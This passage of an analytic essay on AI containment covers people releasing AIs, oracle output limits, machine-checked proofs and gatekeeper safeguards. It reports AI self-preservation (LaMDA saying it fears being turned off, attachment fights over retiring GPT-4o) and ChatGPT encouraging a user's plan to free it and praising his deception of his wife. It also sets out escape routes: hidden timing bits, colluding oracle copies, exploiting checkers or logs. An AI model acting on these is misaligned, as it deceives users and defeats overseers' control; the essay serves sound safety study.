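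One group would talk to an AI that had not been told to seek release, which would show how many people open the box out of curiosity or carelessness. Other groups would talk to a skilled human, an AI limited to short, slow replies, or one of several models of different ability. If the release rate rose steadily with the model's ability, that would be a reason to expect a higher rate with a stronger model. The researchers should also ask gatekeepers every week how they feel about release, to learn whether a change of opinion predicts opening the box, which is unclear from the petition experiments.

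The number of releases would matter more than any average. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the researchers would need to see 300 gatekeepers all keep the box shut to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such people would open it over the same period. They could also have the AI hide a harmless but forbidden function in some of the programs it writes, and count how many gatekeepers run them without noticing. A gatekeeper who never enters the code might still fail that test, as Alice would with her vaccine machine.

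## People who open the box without being tricked

In the role-playing games and the persuasion experiments, the persuader had an assigned or agreed goal. A boxed AI might get out without such a goal, because people can decide for their own reasons to give it more access to the world. Some come to care about the AI, and others expect to profit from it. What the AI does after its release still depends on its aims.

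### The engineer who tested LaMDA

In 2021 Google was testing whether LaMDA, a language model it had built for conversation, was safe enough for public products. One of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, was checking LaMDA's answers for bias, for example against certain religions. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest, and one day it told him it had a soul. It also told him that it was sometimes lonely, felt trapped and was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe that he was talking to a person.

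Lemoine first made his case inside Google. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a confidential document he wrote with a colleague, he conceded that nobody could answer the question definitively yet but urged the company to take it seriously. By his account, a vice president laughed at him. In June 2022 he published an interview with LaMDA that he and his colleague had assembled from several chat sessions. They had edited some of their own questions but none of LaMDA's replies. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. The leave cut off his access to LaMDA, and Google later fired him.

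Lemoine had little power over LaMDA. He told Futurism that he was never on the team that built it, and there is no evidence that he could have copied it or connected it to anything. But he could make its words public. If LaMDA had been a hostile AI with a message for the public, he would have delivered it.

Lemoine sympathized with LaMDA, but he wanted scientists to study it and did not demand its release. He also told Futurism that Google had been about to launch a chatbot in the fall of 2022 and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He said he was leaning toward shelving humanlike AI for thirty years or so. Someone can evidently believe that an AI is a person and still want to keep it from the public. But his willingness to make sacrifices for his belief is worrying. He lost his job and, at the time of the interview, still thought he was right, so the threat of dismissal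 may not be enough to keep a gatekeeper from breaking an employer's rules.

Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. This is the closest any of these cases comes to showing how often people form that belief, although it leaves out anyone who had similar thoughts but didn't share them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the illusion to seeing a face in the moon. The comparison fits the argument because people can see a face there without anyone trying to trick them.

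### Users who wanted to free a chatbot

Early in 2023 another software engineer published an account of falling in love with a chatbot character. He had followed AI safety for years and had thought Lemoine was out of his mind. He set the character up as a girlfriend, talked to her for days, mostly about philosophy, and concluded that she was a person in the same sense he was. Eventually the character asked whether it was ethical to keep her locked up for his amusement. He answered that he couldn't do anything about it because he had no access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run.

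He then started planning to rebuild her with a better memory by training another model on their conversations. His attachment ended when he restarted the chat and the character, now slightly different, boasted about manipulating people. He never carried out the plan, but he thought he might have let a more powerful AI out.

His technical knowledge had not protected him. By his own account, he was depressed and had just come out of a relationship. A laboratory could try to avoid hiring gatekeepers in that condition, but a gatekeeper could also become depressed or go through a breakup after being hired.

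*They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, a September 2025 CNN story by Gold, describes a man in upstate New York who went from planning to building. The story calls him by his middle name, James. He is a married father who works in technology. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT, and he was shocked when it remembered their earlier chats without his help. He didn't know that OpenAI had improved its memory. By June he believed that ChatGPT was sentient and was trying to "free the digital God from its prison".

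James spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and coached him through the setup, and he pasted the commands into the machine. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and the chatbot praised the cover story because it "buys us time". Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) adds that he hid the project from OpenAI in case the company shut it down.

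The project lasted nine weeks and ended when James read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks and recognized himself in it. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and Brooks escaped the delusion by taking ChatGPT's claims to another company's chatbot. James admits that the system in his basement was only "very slightly cool". It was not ChatGPT, because he couldn't get the weights from OpenAI.

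It's debatable whether ChatGPT tricked James. It encouraged a false belief and helped him mislead his wife. But James suspects that an earlier conversation about AI becoming sentient had led it to role-play without his realizing it. Neither report gives any sign that it had a plan of its own. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and James would have liked help with a rescue. A reader of the transcript could still have mistaken the conversation for an escape plot. If James had worked at OpenAI and been able to copy the weights, it might not have mattered much whether ChatGPT was really plotting.

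None of this shows how common such behavior is. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, though Michigan Public's story notes that NPR could not verify the figure. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people would try to free a chatbot. It covers signs of illness whatever their cause, and most of these people presumably have no such wish. It also misses anyone who is well and has concluded, after careful thought, that confining an AI is wrong. James now helps moderate a support group that Brooks co-founded. It has around 200 members, but many are worried relatives, and nobody has counted how many users have tried to do what James did.

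### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Unlike Lemoine and James, who acted more or less alone, the defenders of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted together and in public. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". The posts came from 381 accounts, so they show only how the most vocal users felt.

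OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it tried again to retire GPT-4o, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people. Some of them used OpenAI's paid service for programmers, where GPT-4o was still available, to train their own copy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that others planned protests outside the company's headquarters. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on February 13.

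Few of the campaigners asked for anything like a release. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months and used a language model to sort them by demand. Of the posts that made a demand, 42 percent called for OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o, 46 percent called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 12 percent made claims about the rights or welfare of users or AIs. Only 3.5 percent called for long-term preservation or independent use, such as by publishing the weights so that people could run the model themselves. Wu hasn't finished checking the sorting, so these shares are approximate.

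Much of the anger was about how OpenAI treated its customers. Lai found that 52 percent of the posts using words like "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice, though the first group had only 31 posts. People also get angry when a company discontinues a favorite camera or brand of shampoo, so anger at losing a product doesn't by itself show that the product tricked them.

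The campaigners could do little individually beyond cancelling their subscriptions, but in August 2025 they collectively got OpenAI to bring back a model it had withdrawn. This matters for containment because operators need to be able to shut an AI down as well as keep it in. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. At least one member of OpenAI's technical staff seems to have had doubts about the model itself. Wu quotes their post from November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

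The second retirement is somewhat reassuring because it shows that a company can switch off a model people love. But OpenAI waited until only one user in a thousand was choosing the model and OpenAI had a replacement ready. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in its most popular model would have neither advantage.

OpenAI attributed the first reversal to feedback from paying subscribers, most of whom had probably never thought about AI containment. Their attachment to the model gave the company a commercial reason to keep it running, and companies have plenty of other reasons to give AIs more freedom.

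### Releasing an AI on purpose

Boxing assumes that the people who build an AI want to keep it boxed, which Kaj Sotala has questioned. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists reasons why builders might release it voluntarily, and his *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) adds that criminals or terrorists might do so to cause harm.

Sotala lists profit and competition first. An AI that could run a company might do it faster and more cheaply than people, and without office politics. Once one firm hands over control, its rivals have to do the same or lose business. Sotala thought the risk of a malfunction might hold back large, established firms, but that startups would take that risk to overtake them. He pointed to automated trading, where financial firms still trust programs with enormous sums even though a software fault cost Knight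 Capital $440 million in 2012.

A company might release an AI even if it fully understood the danger, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that release would earn the company $10 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so release is a bad bargain for the world. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it expects to come out $5 billion ahead. If a competitor is about to release a similar AI anyway, the company has even less reason to hold back, because it would give up the profit and might suffer the disaster regardless.

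People might also release an AI for ethical reasons. Sotala suggested that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves to act for itself, even while knowing that it cannot suffer. Evidence that the AI feels nothing would not be enough to stop such a designer from opening the box.

Desperation would be the hardest reason to argue with. Sotala credits the point to James Miller, who observed in 2012 that people close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AI they knew to be dangerous. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of surviving without the AI's help and a 10 percent chance with it. If they care only about their own survival, they should let it out, even if everyone dies in the other 90 percent of cases. A gatekeeper who was entirely reliable when hired could be in this position after a terminal diagnosis.

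Sotala's remaining reason is that developers may be confident that their AI is too weak to do serious harm, or that its aims are good. They may be right, and Chalmers hoped that a period of observation would lead to a release based on good evidence. But developers may also be wrong without anyone deceiving them, for example because they ran too few tests.

An AI that people depend on could also take charge without leaving its box. Sotala thinks employees might follow its advice because they could lose their jobs for going against an AI that has never been wrong. He cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures strictly to avoid blame. Following the AI's recommendations would give them even better protection from blame.

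### Whether anyone is keeping a gate

Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that skeptics used to tell them nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Companies have since connected their models to the internet and let the models run whatever code they write, without any AI having to persuade them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to profit, since an AI that can read your email and browse the web makes more money.

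The companies could answer that they connect only models they consider safe enough. This is confidence in Sotala's sense, and for today's models it may be justified. In 2016 Sotala thought it reasonable that researchers took no such precautions, because their systems were nowhere near general intelligence, and he hoped they would start when the systems became more capable. But as models become more capable, companies have more commercial reason to give them access, and that access becomes more dangerous. For example, a very capable model with access to your bank account could do your taxes, while a weak model with the same access would be a nuisance.

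More than a billion people now use AI. An ordinary user can't release the model, as a gatekeeper in the original sense could, but she can give it access to her own email, money and computer. If one user in a million would give an AI whatever it asked for, a billion users would include a thousand such people. No laboratory selected or trained them, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there are far too many conversations for people to monitor effectively. It makes sense to ask whether a single gatekeeper will hold out, but some of a billion users will certainly give in, so it is more useful to ask how much damage an AI could do with what they control.

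Most users who want to free an AI can't do very much. James had a basement and about $1,000 to spend. Someone who manages the computers of a hospital or an electricity company controls much more, and may use the same chatbot. The company that owns the model also still controls its weights, so the people in the GPT-4o campaign who wanted their own copy had to settle for imitations. But some companies publish their models' weights, and once other people have copies, nobody can take them back.

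A careful laboratory can't solve this alone. Sotala noted that containing one group's AI may do little good if another group later sets its own free. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, control of the future would go to an AI from a more reckless developer. They assume that a boxed AI is useless to its owner, but it may not be. A laboratory that could safely get good security software or medical research from a boxed AI might better prepare the world before anyone else built an equally powerful one. Its lead would probably last months, not decades, so the value of the box would depend on how the laboratory used that time.

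### New models and periods of testing

Boxing may still be useful in the period before each new model's release, when only its developers can interact with it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that companies don't give models internet access during training, though they add that the training computers themselves are online. Lemoine told Futurism that Google had held back a system comparable to Bard, its first public chatbot, for more than two years while it worked on safety, and that the most sophisticated system he ever used was still not public. The mathematical results that OpenAI announced in October 2026 also came from an unreleased model.

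In this period, the original picture of the box is fairly accurate. A limited number of people deal with a model that may be more capable than anything outside, and their employer can still decide not to release it. The developers also know least about the model at this point, so a box is most useful then. They can run some checks before any staff talk to the model.

A box used for testing has to last only as long as the tests. In the earlier example, the risk reached 63 percent over a thousand conversations, but it would be about 5 percent over fifty. A laboratory that lets hundreds of employees try the model, as Google did with LaMDA, will quickly pass a thousand conversations. Restricting who can talk to the model may therefore do more good than shortening the tests.

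Lemoine's case is a warning here too, because he met LaMDA during such a period. Google had asked him to look for faults in the unreleased model as part of a safety review, and he came to see it as a person. Keeping the model inside the company reduces the number of people who might become attached to it, but those who remain work with it all day and are much closer to the weights than James was.

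Competition also affects how long testing lasts, though perhaps less than people assume. Lemoine told Futurism that OpenAI had not forced Google to release its chatbot, because Google had already been preparing to launch one at about the same time as ChatGPT. He had left Google by then and may not have known what its executives were thinking. Even without a rival, every month of testing costs a company a month of sales, and a tester who wants another month usually has to justify it without having found anything wrong.

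## Limiting what the AI can say

Before anyone knows a new model's aims, testers can at least limit the answers it gives them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered several such limits for an oracle AI in 2012. Operators could ask only narrow questions, prefer answers they can check and reverse, allow no replies except "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and reset the AI after each answer. These limits address different threats, so operators would do better to combine them than to rely on one.

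### Narrow questions and checkable answers

A broad question lets the AI choose the subject. If a researcher asks how to treat a certain cancer, the AI can recommend a drug, a new laboratory or a larger budget for AI, and argue for whichever it prefers. If she asks whether compound A binds to a certain protein more tightly than compound B, it has little room to bring up anything else. Narrow questions protect her from advice she didn't ask for, but not from false answers. They also leave most of the hard thinking to her, because she has to know which compounds are worth asking about. If she lets each answer decide her next question, the AI regains some influence over the subject, since an answer in favor of A sends her toward drugs like A.

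Operators can catch false answers by checking them, as when the researcher measures the binding herself. Checking every answer may take as much work as doing without the AI, so operators may prefer to check a random sample. Suppose they check one answer in ten and a check always exposes a lie. They will catch an AI that lies 20 times with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, but an AI that lies once has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. Because random checks would probably miss a single lie told when the answer matters most, operators should also check any answer before taking a serious action based on it.

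Reversible steps limit the harm from faults that the checks miss. A hospital can try a new way of scheduling operations for a month and go back to the old one if patients do worse, but nobody can take back a modified virus once it has been released. Even a reversible step does lasting harm if nobody notices the problem in time. Reading an answer is also hard to reverse, because operators can delete a message but can't make the gatekeeper forget it.

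### Yes, no or undetermined

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information. Twenty such replies can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different transcripts, so an AI has to carry out any plan through one of those sequences. Adding "undetermined" as a third option lets each reply carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which raises the total from 20 bits to about 32. The AI can then choose from 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, transcripts, more than 3,300 times as many. The third option may still be worth having, because some questions have no correct yes-or-no answer. If a drug never had any side effects, for example, either answer to "Have the side effects stopped?" will mislead people.

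English text carries about one bit of information per letter, by a standard estimate. Twenty yes-or-no replies carry about as much as four words, and 32 bits about as much as six. The AI in the debating experiments averaged 294 words per reply, or roughly 1,500 bits. Limiting it to human speed and length made it less persuasive, but allowing only yes-or-no answers is a far tighter limit.

Fewer bits make it harder for the AI to tailor persuasion to a particular reader. Suppose one message in a trillion would persuade a certain gatekeeper to open the box. If the permitted messages were chosen at random, a set of a million would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a successful one, and a set of 3.5 billion would have about a 1-in-290 chance. A reply of 1,500 bits allows around 10⁴⁵¹ messages, so an enormous number of them would work. A yes-or-no channel is probably safer than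 this suggests, because the operators write the questions. The AI can't plead, flatter or tell a sad story about its imprisonment unless the questions already contain that content.

A single wrong answer can still do as much harm as people allow it to. If a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe and the AI falsely answers "yes", that one bit could lead to thousands of deaths. If the operators ask whether to release the AI, one bit is enough to get it out. The number of bits limits how many different messages the AI can send, but the damage depends on what people do after reading them. A sensible rule is to assume the AI will pick the worst permitted answer, and to ask the question only if the result would be tolerable. Operators can apply this rule to one yes-or-no question by imagining that they follow each answer, but they can't do this for a million combinations of twenty answers.

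The count is also too low if the AI can choose when to reply. If it can answer in any of the 600 seconds in ten minutes, it could send log₂ 600, or about 9.2, extra bits with each reply, about nine times as much information as the reply itself. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposes a filter that accepts the AI's message during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten. The extra bits matter less if nobody is trying to decode them, but even a casual reader might interpret a long pause as a sign of careful thought.

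People can also defeat the limit on each answer by asking too many questions. Someone who wants a program can ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on, and have a 1,000-character program after 8,000 questions. They would have no more reason to trust it than if the AI had sent it all at once, so the total length of the answers needs a limit too.

The same essay describes a way to get a long answer without letting the AI choose its contents. People ask only for solutions that a machine can check, and the filter reports only whether the AI has supplied a valid one. To get a proof written in 0s and 1s, they first find the length of the shortest proof, then ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0. They write down 0 if the AI supplies one and 1 if it doesn't. They repeat this for each later symbol, keeping the symbols already found. If the AI solves every problem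 that has a solution, the result is the first proof of that length in dictionary order, so the AI can't choose which proof they get.

The essay concedes that this is very inefficient. It also works only if the designers have motivated the AI to find a solution whenever it can. The filter stops the AI from faking a solution, but a hostile AI could withhold one. Each time it chooses whether to withhold a solution, it sends one bit of information that it controls.

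### Resetting the AI and splitting the question

A reset erases whatever the AI has learned about the gatekeeper, including which approaches failed. But after each reset she has to explain her problem from the beginning, and the AI learns more about her from a full explanation than it would from a short follow-up.

The gatekeeper can also restore the AI's memory by accident. If she begins a question with "You told me yesterday that the pump was faulty", the AI learns what it said and that she believed it. Even without such slips, copies of the same AI that face similar questions will tend to reason alike, so they might follow a common plan without exchanging messages, much as two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both go to the railway station.

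Erasing an AI's memory doesn't change what it cares about, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require more than a reset. Their low-bandwidth oracle, which may answer only from a short list, must also care only about the reward for its present answer. An AI that cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but lead to its release when people combine them.

Suppose the operators are sure that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. They have judged each of the 32 possible messages for each half safe, but not the 1,024 combinations. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message, and both gain if it gets them released. Splitting the answer is safe only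 when the operators can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

Answering from a list also works for questions that are more interesting than yes or no. The operators might list 32 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. They act on the answer, wait, and pay the oracle a reward of

(32 − r) ÷ 31,

where r is the chosen company's actual rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. But people may buy the shares because the oracle named the company, and then it earns its reward by causing the rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

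They also suggest a way to reward answers that nobody can mark as right or wrong. If the operators want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The operators may judge this entirely by opinion. This greatly widens the range of questions they can ask, but it also gives the oracle a reason to choose whatever will impress them, and they are fallible.

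### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

All these limits reduce what a hostile AI can do with an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is supposed to give the AI no reason to do harm, because it gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose a hospital asks how many people will come in with heatstroke in July, and a random device hides one answer in a hundred. If the answer is hidden, an automated judge scores the oracle at the end of July by comparing its answer with the actual number. If the answer is shown to the hospital, the oracle gets no reward.

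An accurate forecast scores 1 if it goes unread and earns nothing if someone reads it. People read 99 answers out of 100, so the forecast has an expected reward of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A plea that would certainly persuade the reader to release the oracle has an expected reward of zero, because it earns nothing when read and scores 0 as a forecast when unread. So the oracle does better to send the forecast, even though someone will probably read it.

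The score S has to reward the oracle most for an honest answer. One score that does this is −(F − o)², which penalizes the oracle by the square of its error. If 10 and 20 patients are equally likely, an answer of 15 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses either nothing or 100, for an average of 50. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average it expects. Because only unread answers are scored, this is the average for a July in which nobody reads the forecast.

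That makes the design well suited to warnings. Suppose the oracle forecasts 200 patients, city officials respond by opening cooling centers, and only 50 people fall ill. The forecast was wrong by 150 because the warning worked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes such forecasts as self-negating prophecies and argues that they are what people need when they ask about future risks. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would lose reward whenever a warning worked, so it would have a reason to word its warnings so that nobody acted on them.

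The design works only for questions that an automated judge can settle, and the oracle learns only from unread answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the operators have to ask 100,000 questions to give the oracle 1,000 answers to learn from, unless they ask many questions at once and add up the scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which the device hides answers only in the model of the world that the AI plans with, so people may read every real answer. The designers then have to make sure that the AI plans for the world they specified, even though it acts in a different one.

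In the original design, people have to go without the hidden answers. Suppose the hospital responded to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle. The city would read the second forecast and open its cooling centers, and the first oracle, predicting this, would answer 50 instead of 200. When people did read the first oracle's answer, it would already reflect a warning. To keep the forecasts useful, the city has to face about one July in a hundred with no warning from any oracle, and its officials would be under great pressure to break that rule.

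The automated judge is another weak point. An oracle that can't gain from fooling a human reader may still gain from fooling the judge, for example by sending a message that exploits a fault in the judge's software. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the judge has no such fault. Allowing the oracle to send only a number would reduce this risk. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device, because its whole reward depends on what the device does.

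The most serious difficulty is that the argument works only for an AI whose sole goal is this reward. Training may leave an AI with other goals that the operators may not know about, and the reward rule gives them no way to check. An AI that wanted release for its own sake would give up an expected reward of 0.01 to send the plea.

### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can rely on an AI's answer whatever its goals. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. In the program Lean, a person or an AI writes a precise statement of the theorem and then a proof, and a small part of the program accepts the proof only if every step follows.

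A recent example is the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the most edges anyone has to walk along to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5 percent over the limit. This left open whether some polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions, meaning a formula built from fixed powers of them, always limits the diameter.

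In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still called this "the central open problem in this area". On November 24, OpenAI released an AI's proof that no such polynomial exists. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the question either way. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers had disagreed about the answer and most would not have bet on either side. She hadn't looked at the proof at the time, but she believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

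Huiberts needed to trust only Lean and the formal statement. She didn't have to know what the AI wanted, how it had found the proof or whether it was honest. The AI was not in a box, but the same arrangement would work for one that was. Yudkowsky's oracle, for example, can report only that a checker has confirmed a theorem. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* points out that such an automatic check can remove the channel that a human has to read. It adds that the AI's computer would still give off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do with those.

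The checker then becomes an obvious target. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a bug let a false "disproof" of a well-known conjecture, written with the help of AI, pass Lean. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of learning the cause. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional checkers, one of which has been proved never to accept a contradiction. A hostile AI would now have to get past all of these different programs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

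The proof is also a computer program that somebody has to run, and it can be very long. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at it describes running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. Even if the human reader sees only a single bit, the checking computer receives millions of lines from the AI, so the proof has to be contained too.

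Mathematicians usually want to read the argument too, and the certificate doesn't cover what the AI writes for them. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the formal version that Lean had checked. They concluded that the two don't correspond. A boxed AI that wanted to influence its readers could send a perfect formal proof and put the persuasion in the accompanying paper.

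### Stating the problem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement, and failed attempts to prove it would eventually lead someone to recheck it.

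A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof will pass. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty version that accepts the primes 3 and 3 for every even number from 6 upward, including 20. All six checkers he used accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement he gave them was true. A hostile AI that wrote both the statement and the proof could do the same.

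People can prevent this by writing the statement themselves before the AI starts, or by reading the AI's version very carefully. That is often far less work than reading the proof. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem examined in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) is four lines long. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions. To understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, a reader must read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

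People also overlook what a certificate covers. A few days after OpenAI's October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so because the paper came with Lean code. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the certificates for the Hirsch result cover the disproof and the main bounds.

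Even with a correct statement and a valid proof, someone has to decide what to do with the result. The Hirsch conjecture matters because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner of a polytope. A manager who learned only that the conjecture was false might wrongly conclude that the method is too slow and stop using it. Huiberts explains that real simplex software doesn't work like the textbook version, and that the smallest polytope in the disproof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. She draws the more useful lesson that slightly altering the limits of the problem, a trick programmers already use, provably speeds the method up. It took an expert to see this, and the certificate contains nothing about it.

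A program can check the AI's answers to some practical questions. Suppose a company wants the cheapest way to ship goods from ten warehouses to fifty shops, and has fixed how much each warehouse sends and each shop receives. Along with its plan, the AI can give a price for the goods at every warehouse and every shop. If every route costs at least as much as the rise in price between its warehouse and its shop, every plan must cost at least the total rise in the value of the goods, which is the same for all plans. A plan that costs exactly this much must be the cheapest, and a short program can confirm it with simple arithmetic.

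The company still has to describe its problem correctly. If nobody mentioned that a bridge on one route can't carry heavy trucks, the certified plan may send trucks over it. The AI may also be able to choose among equally good plans. If 1,024 plans tie for the lowest cost, its choice can carry ten bits of information that the certificate doesn't restrict. An agreed rule for breaking ties would remove this freedom if a machine could check that the AI had followed it.

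Most of what people would want from a superintelligence is much harder to specify than a shipping plan. A government that asks how to avoid a war can't write down in advance what counts as a correct answer. It could ask the AI for facts that someone can check one at a time, such as a missile's range, but a person would still have to read the advice and judge whether to follow it.

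## Protecting the gatekeeper and dividing the power to release

Since somebody has to read the AI's advice, operators can also try to make that person harder to exploit, or give them less power to do damage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that only a few people need to deal directly with a boxed AI, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, whereas ordinary security training has to reach people all over a large company, most of whom know little about security. However, the few who deal with the AI may face "extremely clever trickery".

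### Screening, training and drills

Babcock and colleagues list some dangers that come from people rather than from the AI. An employee might release the AI for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype will probably attract spies. The high stakes also put staff under stress, which makes mistakes more likely. Screening can help with all of this, but employees change over time, so a laboratory has to screen them more than once.

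Training a few gatekeepers isn't enough if the AI can reach other people. It might hide a message in an image, or vary its computation so that the building's power use carries a signal. An electrician who got such a message might not know that plugging in a certain cable would release the AI. According to Babcock and colleagues, nobody had explored by 2017 how an AI might get people to open the box by accident.

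They suggest having a second set of supervisors watch in real time, and testing gatekeepers with varied drills. In a drill, a staff member might secretly take over the terminal and plead for release, or slip a forbidden function into a program. Weekly drills would reveal a bad gatekeeper fairly quickly, but they can't confirm that a gatekeeper is very good. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fifty drills without a mistake show only that the gatekeeper's failure rate is probably below 6 percent.

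A real attempt is harder to handle than a drill, because whoever investigates it may have to read what the AI wrote. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) warns that a superintelligent AI could plan for people to shut it down and read its logs, and use the logs to escape. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an alarm might need to hide the details of what set it off. But staff who never learn why an alarm went off may decide that it is faulty and disable it.

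### Separating the people who talk from the people who can release

In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper talked to the AI and could also open the box alone. A laboratory can give these jobs to different people. Turchin's first rule against manipulation is that no single person should have the authority to let the AI out. Under a stricter version, the person who talks to the AI cannot open the box, and the people who can open it are not allowed to talk to the AI or read what it writes.

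The AI then has to persuade the talker, who has to persuade the others. If the first step works 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the chance of release falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. But the second step may be easier than it looks, because the request now comes from a trusted colleague who sincerely believes in it. The others would be safer if they relied on evidence that didn't come through the talker, such as tests that other staff had run.

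This separation doesn't prevent harm the AI can cause without being released. Alice could build a vaccine machine with something hidden in it even if she had no key to the box. To prevent this, a laboratory would also have to divide the power to act on the AI's answers. One person could receive the design, and others could decide whether to build it.

### What a committee is worth

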